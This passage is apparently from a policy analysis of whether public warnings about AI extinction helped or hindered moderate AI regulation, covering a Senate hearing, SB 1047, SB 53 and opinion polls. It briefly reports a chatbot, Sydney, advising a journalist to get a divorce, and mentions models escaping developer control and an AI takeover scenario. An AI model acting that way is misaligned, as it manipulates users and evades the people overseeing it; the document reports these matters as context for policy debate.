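- Montgomery wanted companies to disclose how they train their models and how well they perform, rules for the riskiest uses, and impact assessments.

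The senator raised a scenario in which everyone dies, and the witnesses responded with mostly moderate measures. The exchange shows that people can discuss extinction and moderate policy together without the first derailing the second. It does not show that raising extinction helped, because Altman had already proposed licensing and testing in his opening statement, and Montgomery had already proposed impact assessments in hers.

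Late in the hearing, Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, asked whether the letter's signatories were right to want a six-month moratorium on "any further AI development". Marcus corrected him, saying the letter covered only systems like a future GPT-5. Altman thought the letter's framing was wrong, and that audits and safety standards mattered more than a fixed period of time. Blumenthal favoured "safeguards and protections" but opposed "a flat stop sign", because America's adversaries would carry on. Cory Booker, a Democrat, said that nobody was pausing.

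Blumenthal's remark comes closest in the hearing to showing a contrast effect in a legislator's own words. He compared safeguards with a halt and preferred safeguards. However, he had called for testing, disclosure and liability in his opening statement, before anyone mentioned a pause, so the comparison helped him describe a position he already held. The halt he rejected was also the letter's six-month pause, not Yudkowsky's permanent shutdown.

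Opponents of stricter rules can use the same comparison. Montgomery said in her opening statement that there was no need to "slam the brakes on innovation", and later told Senator Lindsey Graham that she did not think a new AI agency was necessary, though she softened this when Booker questioned her. Next to a demand for a halt, IBM's preferred rules can look like the middle ground just as easily as a licensing agency can.

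Senators Blumenthal, Graham, Booker and Chris Coons gave a different reason for wanting to act. They all said that Congress had failed to deal with social media and should not repeat the mistake. That regret predated the TIME op-ed by years.

Marcus, one of the best-known advocates of moderate rules, said he had signed the letter to draw attention to how serious the problems were, and agreed with Booker that a pause was not realistic. He dates his turn from technical writing to policy to mid-February 2023, about six weeks before the op-ed. He attributes it to Microsoft releasing a chatbot known as Sydney and keeping it on the market after it advised a journalist to get a divorce.

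### What people in government said later

The best-known story about Biden's own views comes from Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, who told the Associated Press in October 2023 that at Camp David the two of them had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI. Reed said that if Biden had not already been worried, he had plenty more to worry about afterwards. This is quite good testimony, because Reed was in the room and had nothing to gain by crediting a film. But he was telling reporters an amusing story on the day Biden signed his executive order on AI, and the administration had already been working on the subject for months.

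In a speech on 26 October 2023, a few days before his AI safety summit, British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak quoted the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk, the mildest of the three documents from that spring. He also told the public not to lose sleep over the risk and said that Britain would not rush to regulate. Instead, he announced a government institute to test advanced models. The statement probably helped to produce some government testing, but it did not persuade him to impose rules on companies.

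In 2025, Vice President J. D. Vance read a more alarming text, *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies lose control of their systems. When an interviewer then asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too. In the essay MIRI published that year, Soares recalls that some friends took this as a sign that Vance was committed to a suicidal race, while Soares was pleased that Vance was discussing the real issue. They disagreed in the same way about Senator Ted Cruz, who had asked Elon Musk, rather dismissively, how real the prospect of killer robots was. Soares admits that such evidence is hard to interpret.

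David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Donald Trump's AI adviser, is the most prominent official to have attacked the warnings. In October 2025, he accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulations that would suit it, after one of the company's founders published an essay about fearing what AI was becoming. His attack resembles the guilt by association that moderates worry about, because Anthropic has mostly asked for moderate measures, such as transparency rules. But Sacks accused the company of self-interest, not of making absurd claims. He opposed state regulation of AI anyway, and nothing suggests he would have welcomed a reporting rule if Yudkowsky had not spoken out.

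The best evidence of harm would be testimony from an official who was open to a reporting rule but lost interest because of the op-ed. Such officials are hard to find in the public record, perhaps because there are few of them or because they have no reason to give interviews about losing interest.

### Soares's dinner

Soares's favourite example of a blunt warning being well received is a dinner with an unnamed elected official, which he dated to late 2024 in the discussion of his essay. He had encouraged the other guests to say what they really thought about AI, and the boldest claim anyone made was that future systems might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that they were more worried about AI improving itself, becoming superintelligent and wiping out humanity, perhaps starting in as little as three years.

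The story shows that the guests misjudged their host or companion, and that timidity can be a mistake. But the official arrived with the belief, so nobody at the table had persuaded them of it. Soares does not say where the belief came from. It could have come from the op-ed, a staff member, or using ChatGPT.

His other main evidence is how people responded to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* before publication. He and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one said they had no time. Cold emails to celebrities mostly went unanswered, and most people who work in AI declined to comment. Prominent people whom the two could reach through a distant acquaintance were much keener. Soares tried to keep a table of every attempt, but says it "quickly devolved into chaos".

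Five out of seven is a good result, but even if the seven were a random sample of security professionals, the share of the profession who would praise the book could be anywhere from about 29% to 96%. They were not a random sample, because people usually don't request endorsements from those they expect to dislike a book.

Soares says that most elected officials declined to comment on the book. He says some praised it in private, but none of the members of Congress who did so had been willing to endorse it publicly. His account is more believable because it is awkward for him. It suggests that in 2025, at least a few members of Congress took the maximalist argument seriously but thought being associated with it would harm them. If so, being publicly close to MIRI might hurt a moderate group even with officials who privately agree with MIRI.

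People who replied to the essay raised several objections. One agreed that speakers should not act ashamed of their concerns but did not believe the book's thesis, and argued that a person can be just as direct about a milder claim, such as that there is a real threat to humanity's existence and society should do more about it. Another noticed that all of Soares's examples of good statements began with the speaker's own opinion, while his bad examples told listeners what they ought to think, and suggested that officials may have liked being free to disagree. A third found it annoying when people treat contentious claims as obvious, and thought listeners would too.

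These replies all point to the same gap. Soares's stories are about officials who responded well to a concern, and the speaker's confidence, politeness, reputation and choice of words all changed together. A friend of his who had worked on AI legislation in California had thought his approach was wrong, but admitted that the endorsements were "slightly breaking" the friend's view of what people would accept. Still, the friend said that even if courage worked in 2025, it might not have worked in 2023, when the op-ed appeared.

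Soares wrote in the discussion that he began meeting congressional staff in the summer of 2023, and that their reaction was a large part of why he proposed the book to Yudkowsky. Some offices were evidently still willing to talk to MIRI staff a few months after the op-ed ran with MIRI's name on it, though he cannot say how many would have been willing without the op-ed.

### ControlAI's briefings

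ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, has kept better records than Soares. Its staff brief British legislators about the risk of extinction, then ask them to support a public statement that repeats the warning and calls for the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems. ControlAI's experience is unusually relevant because it combines a maximalist warning with a moderate request.

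García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* covers the first round of briefings, from late 2024 to mid-May 2025. Just over a third of the legislators she briefed were in the House of Commons, about as many were in the House of Lords, and the rest were in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* brings the total to 140 first briefings, 126 with the legislators themselves and 14 with only their staff.

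ControlAI now lists more than 100 British supporters. They include Viscount Camrose, minister for AI in Sunak's government, and Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP and former minister. In its impact report for 2025, ControlAI also takes credit for two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament.

A politician's signature is better evidence of support than an anecdote because anyone can check it and the politician is accountable for it. The signatures are evidence against the claim that no serious politician will endorse an extinction warning. The signers are only about 6% of the roughly 1,750 members of Britain's parliaments and assemblies, but ControlAI had met only a small share of those members.

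The success rate of the briefings is harder to work out because some of the 110 legislators who signed never had one. Dividing 110 by the roughly 150 briefings gives nearly three-quarters, but that includes the supporters who were never briefed. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that ControlAI's British subscribers sent over 10,000 emails and persuaded five to ten legislators, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. Legislators who accept a meeting about extinction are also likely to be more sympathetic than those who ignore the invitation.

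ControlAI also can't say how much the word "extinction" contributed. Most legislators met two well-prepared people who gave them their full attention, explained a new subject and made a clear request. Staff who talked about fraud or lost jobs might have collected as many signatures for binding regulation, or more. ControlAI could test this by choosing at random which legislators hear which warning. But with 70 briefings of each kind, the difference would have to be about 24 percentage points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

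ControlAI has since gone further, drafting an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in the Commons. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills of this kind very rarely become law. People who signed a request for regulation did not agree to a ban, but a company that suspected moderate requests were a first step towards prohibition would find some support in the bill.

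### Who speaks and who stays silent

Even honest campaigners can misjudge how officials reacted to the op-ed, because they mostly meet officials who are willing to meet them. Suppose that 100 officials read it, and that it made 10 of them more interested in regulating AI and 30 less interested. If half of the 10 later agree to meet a campaigner but only 5% of the 30 do, the campaigner will meet about five people whom the op-ed won over and one or two whom it put off. The campaigner will conclude that the op-ed worked, even though it put off three times as many officials as it won over.

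The bias can also go in the opposite direction. An official who thinks Yudkowsky is a crank may say so to a sympathetic moderate lobbyist, while an official who was impressed has no reason to bring him up. The lobbyist will then hear mostly complaints. Both camps could report their conversations faithfully and still disagree about what officials think.

Memory adds its own distortions. After the AI incidents of 2026, an official who laughed in 2023 has good reason to recall having been worried all along. Advocates raise money and build careers on the claim that their approach works. The accounts most worth trusting come from a named person, describe a particular event, and do the speaker no favours:

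| Account | Who vouches for it | Particular event? | Against the speaker's interest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus signed the letter for attention and thought a pause unrealistic | Marcus, under oath | Yes | Somewhat |
| Marcus moved into policy because of Sydney | Marcus, under oath | Yes | No |
| A film added to Biden's worries | Reed | Yes | No, but he gained little |
| An elected official feared superintelligence | Soares, about an unnamed person | Yes | No |
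| Members of Congress praised the book only in private | Soares, about unnamed people | No | Yes |
| Endorsements surprised a sceptical friend | Soares, about an unnamed person | Partly | Yes, for the friend |
| More than 100 British legislators backed a warning | ControlAI, with a public list | Partly | No |

Only Marcus's account of the letter meets all three tests, and only if admitting that he signed a demand he thought unrealistic counts as speaking against his own interest. No account of the op-ed meets all three. Of the two accounts that clearly go against the speaker's interest, one suggests that politicians still attach a stigma to the maximalist argument, while the other suggests that the stigma is weaker than a moderate had assumed.

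### A survey of local officials

One group of researchers avoided most of these problems by questioning officials who had not volunteered an opinion. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, used random samples of elected officials from American counties, towns and cities. They surveyed 524 in the spring of 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. The samples were independent, so the researchers compared two sets of officials rather than following the same people. The questions were identical:

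| Local officials' views | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| Republicans who agree | 43% | 68% |
| Democrats who agree | 75% | 84% |
| AI's overall effect until 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| AI's overall effect until 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |

Treating the samples as simple random ones, the 95% confidence interval for the rise in support for regulation is

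18 ± 1.96 × √(56 × 44/524 + 74 × 26/504) ≈ 18 ± 5.7 points.

Chance therefore can't explain the increase, and neither can a change in party balance, because Republicans, who are less keen on regulation, made up a slightly larger share of the second sample. The increase was 16 points larger among Republicans than among Democrats, with a margin of error of about 11 points, so the gap between the parties probably narrowed.

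Local officials became both more pessimistic about AI and more supportive of regulating it between the first survey and the second, which began after the op-ed, the pause letter and Hinton's warning. If those messages had discredited regulation among officials in general, support should have fallen, or at least risen less among Republicans, who tend to distrust regulation. This is the strongest evidence in this section that the events of 2023 did not severely damage support for moderate policy among officeholders.

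It is much weaker evidence that the warnings helped. The first survey took place about ten months before the op-ed and half a year before ChatGPT was released. Hatz and colleagues point to ChatGPT as the likely cause but accept that they cannot rule out others. They did not ask whether respondents had read the op-ed, and their general question about regulation is as vague as YouGov's. They also asked about some specific measures. Across the two years, 72% supported rules to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair, and 52% supported audits of hiring software for bias.

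Local officials also differ from the people Soares and ControlAI meet. More than half did not feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought their local government was unlikely to have to make any in the next few years. Presumably few of them have been visited by an AI campaigner of either kind, so their answers are weak evidence of how a senator's staff decide whose calls to return. Hatz and colleagues knew of only one earlier survey of American policymakers' opinions on AI, and its 690 respondents were local officials too.

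## California's SB 1047 and the bills that followed

Hatz and colleagues asked local officials about regulation in general. In 2024, California's legislators and governor had to decide on a specific moderate bill, SB 1047, and some of its main backers were known for warning about extinction. If association with such warnings reduces support for a bill, the record of SB 1047 should show some of that loss.

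State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, aimed SB 1047 at developers that spend more than $100 million training a model. They would have had to test their models for the ability to cause mass casualties or comparable damage, follow a written safety plan, and hire an outside auditor. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that they would also have needed a way to turn off models they controlled. According to The American Prospect, California's attorney general could have sued a developer whose model caused harm or was about to, if the developer had ignored its safety plan or the plan fell short of industry practice. The bill also protected whistleblowers and set out plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster.

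*Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called SB 1047 the "bare minimum" for effective regulation and pointed out that companies would not need a licence.

Three groups sponsored the bill: the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement of May 2023; Encode Justice, a youth movement; and Economic Security California Action, a progressive group that wanted CalCompute. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story*, a blog post sympathetic to the sponsors, adds that the author's former girlfriend had explained AI risk to a state senator some months before, and that Wiener had attended discussions of AI's future in San Francisco in 2023.

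The state Senate first passed the bill by 32 votes to 1, with seven abstentions. After a summer of lobbying and several amendments in the industry's favour, the Assembly passed it by 49 to 15 and the Senate approved the final text by 29 to 9. Opposition in the Senate had grown even though the amendments made the bill milder. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

### What the opponents argued

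Opponents had many complaints, and only some of them concerned extinction. The table sorts seven documents against the bill, with Newsom's veto message for comparison:

| Document | Extinction or science fiction | Unproven danger | Open models | Cost or liability | State overreach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz, letter to Wiener | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lofgren, letter to Wiener | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
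| Lofgren and Eshoo, letter to the Assembly's speaker | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| NetChoice and seven other groups, letter to Newsom | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Chamber of Progress, press release | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Open letter from researchers and founders | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ball, article in Pirate Wires | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Newsom, veto message | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |

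Four of the seven tie the bill to extinction or science fiction, but all seven complain about cost or liability. The seven are not a random sample of the opposition, but they include its most detailed case, a 14-page letter from Andreessen Horowitz (2024), the venture capital firm that led the campaign against the bill. The firm argued that the bill would cover start-ups, expose executives to perjury charges, discourage the release of open models (which anyone can download and modify) and interfere with interstate commerce. It did not mention extinction, though it objected to Wiener calling the bill's opponents fearmongers.

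Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, made the clearest argument from association by an elected official. In a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she told Wiener that his bill was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and neglected misinformation, discrimination and lost jobs. She was using the distraction hypothesis as a reason to reject a safety rule. She also objected to the bill's treatment of open models and its shutdown requirement. Twelve days later, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to the speaker of the Assembly and complained of "speculative misuse", without using the word "existential".

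Industry groups were more scornful. The trade group Chamber of Progress, in *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*, accused legislators of acting on "science fiction fantasies" and compared the bill to *Blade Runner* and *The Terminator*. In NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), eight groups called the harms "entirely theoretical" and cited research that found no existential threat from large language models. But the harm they quoted from the bill was a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties, so they were using evidence about one danger to dismiss a different one.

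In *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, Dean Ball, a policy researcher sceptical of AI regulation, argued that "doomers" funded by effective altruists had captured AI policy before anyone else got involved, and that the Center for AI Safety had drafted the bill "in all but name". He listed the bill alongside far more drastic proposals from other groups, including a plan to outlaw all advanced AI development outside one international consortium. A reader could easily conclude that a rule about safety plans was the first step towards such a ban.

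Others made the same point more briefly. The Stack's *California pushes forward with AI regulations targeting Big Tech* quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, blaming the "illusion of 'existential risks' pushed by a handful of delusional think tanks". Fortune (2024) reports that Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, answered a list of the bill's supporters with "EA just doing EA things". The *Open Letter*, signed by 228 researchers, founders and others, is about open models and investment, but one signatory added a comment about "doomsayers" and another complained of "fear mongering".

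So the association did happen, and it reached a member of Congress. The opponents drew their evidence from the sponsors' funding, the extinction concerns of people around the bill, and the bill's text. None of the seven documents mentions Yudkowsky, the op-ed or airstrikes on datacentres, and the Center for AI Safety would have been open to the same attack even if TIME had never published the op-ed.

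Senator Scott Wiener avoided extinction rhetoric, but opponents evidently attributed it to him anyway. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, describes the dangers as cyberattacks on infrastructure, weapons of mass destruction and automated crime. He told an interviewer that he was not a doomer "in any respect", and recalled some opponents calling the whole subject science fiction and people who worked on safety a cult.

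### What Newsom objected to

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill covered only large, expensive models, although smaller ones might prove as dangerous. He also complained that it could hold back innovation, ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and did not rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI. He did not mention extinction, doomers, open models, perjury or the shutdown requirement. He rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and thought a California-only approach might well be justified.

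One phrase connects the veto to the argument about speculative risks. Lofgren told Wiener that she supported AI governance "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", shortly before she criticised his focus on existential ones. Newsom used the same eight words to praise federal work on AI safety. His staff may have taken them from her or from a common source, or the match may be a coincidence. In *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), Lofgren thanked him for vetoing the bill and repeated that any framework should be based on "empirical data". The milder form of the association argument, that the bill dealt with dangers nobody had demonstrated, seems to have reached the governor.

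Newsom may have had reasons for the veto beyond those in his public message. Astral Codex Ten suspects that donors influenced him, including Ron Conway, an investor who gave $200,000 to help Newsom survive a 2021 recall vote and reportedly lobbied against the bill. The American Prospect calculated that Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, who represent parts of Silicon Valley, had received $4.2 million over their careers from AI companies, AI investors and software companies whose trade groups opposed the bill. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, also publicly opposed it. Donations do not prove motive, but these politicians had reasons to listen to the industry regardless of what anyone wrote about extinction.

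### Polls with opposite results

Supporters and opponents both polled Californians, and the results depended heavily on what respondents heard first:

| Date in 2024 | Who was behind the poll | What respondents heard | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | AIPI | Cyberattacks and bioweapons; red tape, lost companies and "fear mongering" | 59% | 20% |
| 9–12 August | California Chamber of Commerce | Fines for small start-ups, lost jobs and investment | 28% | 46% |
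| 13–14 September | AIPI and Dean Ball | Cyberattacks and bioweapons; harm to open models and concentration of power | 62% | 25% |

The Chamber's poll is nearly worthless as a measure of opinion on the bill. Rosenblatt (2024), in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, first told respondents that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs. He then described a law under which "small startup companies" might pay tens of millions of dollars for disobeying "state bureaucrats", and gave no argument in its favour. The bill did allow large fines, which Andreessen Horowitz put at 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model above the $100 million threshold, that is at least $10 million and $30 million. But few small start-ups spend $100 million on training a model, even if the firm was right that some would.

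AIPI wanted the bill to pass, so the poll it designed with Ball, an opponent, deserves the most weight. In AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, 68% of Democrats, 58% of independents and 53% of Republicans supported the bill. Support was 34 points higher than in the Chamber's poll a month earlier. With about 1,000 respondents in each, the margin of error on that difference is only about

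√(3.5² + 3.1²) ≈ 4.7 points,

so the wording must explain most of it. The American Prospect lists three more polls by supporters, all with favourable results: 77% in May for the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, and 65% and 70% for AIPI in August.

None of the three wordings in the table mentions extinction, so they cannot show whether that word would have reduced support for the bill. The July poll comes closest, because AIPI (2024) told respondents that opponents accused the bill's supporters of fear mongering. A majority still supported the bill. Republicans favoured it by 44% to 33%, according to AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). Their support was nine points higher in September, when the question omitted the accusation, but other wording had changed too. If each sample had about 250 Republicans, the margin of error on that change would also be nearly nine points.

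The joint poll also offers a rough test of whether association with particular people affected opinion. AIPI and Ball told respondents that the bill's supporters included Hinton, Bengio and Elon Musk, as well as the *Los Angeles Times* and a large union, and that its critics included Pelosi and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed. Only 48% then sided with the supporters, against 33% with the critics. The share siding with the supporters was 18 points below support for the bill among Democrats, but only 6 points below it among Republicans. This may simply reflect Democrats taking their cue from Pelosi and Breed and being put off by Musk, rather than a reaction against Hinton and Bengio, who are probably the best-known scientists warning of extinction. The question also asked which side people agreed with, rather than whether they supported the bill.

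The Chamber had a strong incentive to use the most damaging argument its pollster could find, and it chose lost jobs and bureaucracy. That choice is slight evidence that opponents did not think extinction was the bill's weakest point with voters.

### SB 53

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener (2025), in *Scaling Laws*, a podcast, still called it a frontier AI safety bill, so its backers had not disguised its purpose. They had changed what it required:

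| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Follow a safety plan, hire an auditor, be able to shut models down | Publish and follow a safety plan, report serious incidents |
| Lawsuits over catastrophic harm | Yes | No, only fines for breaking the bill's own rules |
| New board for frontier models | Yes | No |
| Whistleblower protection and CalCompute | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's position | Benefits "likely outweigh its costs" | Endorsed it |

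The description of the danger changed much less. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from causes such as weapons, cyberattacks or a model that escapes its developer's control. Newsom signed this law, which names loss of control, the danger behind most warnings of extinction, a year after he vetoed a bill whose sponsor spoke mainly of weapons and crime. He signed it less than two weeks after Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which is some evidence that association with maximalists is not enough to defeat a moderate measure.

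SB 53 also applies only to models trained with a very large amount of computing power, and its heaviest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Newsom's main objection to SB 1047, that it regulated models based on their size, would have applied to SB 53 too, yet he signed it. This suggests that the size threshold was not the deciding reason for his SB 1047 veto.

Industry's position may have mattered more. Zeff (2025), in *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*, recalls Silicon Valley's fierce campaign against SB 1047 and the "Veto Party" that followed. SB 53 met less resistance. It made no company liable for a catastrophe, and the largest developers had already promised to publish safety plans like those it required. A group of experts Newsom appointed after the veto also gave him political cover by recommending more transparency.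 One of them, Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li, had campaigned against SB 1047.

Comparing SB 1047 with SB 53 cannot isolate the effect of rhetoric, because too much else changed between the two bills. Suppose SB 1047 had a 20% chance of becoming law and SB 53 had a 90% chance. SB 53's lighter duties could explain the entire 70-point difference, or they could explain, for example, 40 points and a friendlier industry the other 30. The probabilities themselves are guesses, since the governor decided on each bill only once. Testing the effect of rhetoric would require many bills with similar provisions whose backers described the danger differently.

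SB 1047 may have acted as a radical flank for SB 53. A company that had spent a summer fighting liability could find a reporting rule attractive by comparison. If so, the contrast came from a stricter bill that had passed both houses and that companies had good reason to fear would return, not from Yudkowsky's moratorium, which no legislature was close to passing. According to Astral Codex Ten, some supporters of SB 1047 warned after the veto that the next bill would be harsher, but SB 53 was milder.

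### State laws in 2026 and the fight in Washington

New York's RAISE Act followed much the same course. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 in return for amendments that brought it closer to SB 53, and legislators settled the final text in 2026. Illinois's SB 315 also passed, as did California's SB 813, which covers independent verification of AI systems, and AB 1405, which covers AI auditors.

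Maximalist warnings were louder by then than in 2023, so they do not make moderate laws impossible. But AI agents had also begun to cause real incidents, which countered the objection that the danger was hypothetical, and some AI companies supported the new rules. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, and Anthropic both welcomed New York's law. The incidents cannot fully explain why the laws passed, because Hochul signed New York's seven months before the attack on Hugging Face. Looking only at bills that passed also misses any that died in committee because they were associated with maximalist warnings.

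The RAISE Act shows how opponents may respond to a moderate measure. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, chose the Act's sponsor, Alex Bores, as its first target when he ran for Congress. It is much less clear whether fear of a shutdown drove the fund's backers, since Andreessen Horowitz had given many other reasons for opposing state regulation.

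The federal government has been more hostile to binding rules than the states have. Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. That August, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, mainly on the ground that companies should not face fifty different sets of rules. The order's main argument did not depend on the "doomer" label, although Sacks had already used it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) had also cited federal policy in opposing SB 1047, but it argued that the bill was premature and would duplicate federal work.

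Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, has since tried to weaken the state's protections against catastrophic risk. Tech Oversight Project's *TOP-PPP POLL* (2026) reports that most voters in his district oppose this. The group campaigns against large technology companies, and the voters were also angry about energy costs from datacentres. Still, the poll gives no sign that catastrophic risk has become a toxic subject in this Republican-held district.

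### Did the warnings arm the opposition or put the subject on the agenda?

The claim that extinction warnings gave opponents something to use rests on Lofgren's first letter, the letter from NetChoice and its allies, the Chamber of Progress press release and Ball's article. These documents show that opponents thought the association with extinction warnings was worth using, but not that it changed anyone's vote, because each writer also had objections that would have applied without it. Ball, for example, disliked "doomers" but still considered moderate measures on their merits. After the veto he wrote that the AI safety movement was a long-term friend of technological progress, and he proposed splitting SB 1047 into smaller pieces, such as whistleblower protection and transparency, which is close to what SB 53 became.

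The other reading is that the bill would not have existed without the warnings. Newsom wrote that SB 1047 had "magnified the conversation about threats" from AI. The bill's sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, claimed in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) that it had brought AI safety to the forefront of a national movement, though they had good reason to find something positive in a defeat. Astral Codex Ten's account of the bill's origins is better evidence, because it describes people who feared extinction talking to a senator before he wrote the bill. However, those conversations were private, and the post does not mention the op-ed.

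Supporters of the bill also used warnings from the companies' own leaders. The Nation (2024) called the industry's resistance a "mask-off moment" because the same companies had said that human-level AI could arrive within five years and might cause extinction. Astral Codex Ten adds that the fight won over some socialists, who had suspected that people worried about extinction were promoting the industry's products. In this case, a moderate bill improved the reputation of the people giving the warnings, which is the reverse of a radical flank effect.

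Soares, by contrast, judged SB 1047's effect on the debate to be somewhere between neutral and quite bad. He thinks it may have helped turn Cruz, Vance, Newsom and Pelosi against regulation, and suspects that it taught people that annual safety reports could deal with the problem. In the discussion of his 2025 essay, a critic argued that a stricter bill would have been easier to attack, and asked who would have switched to supporting it. Soares replied that he had advised making the bill explicitly about the threat of extinction, with provisions to match. He recalls expecting that version to be less likely to pass but better for the conversation, though he admits that this may be hindsight. The critic still thought that SB 1047 would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover, even though it fell far short of the regulation they wanted.
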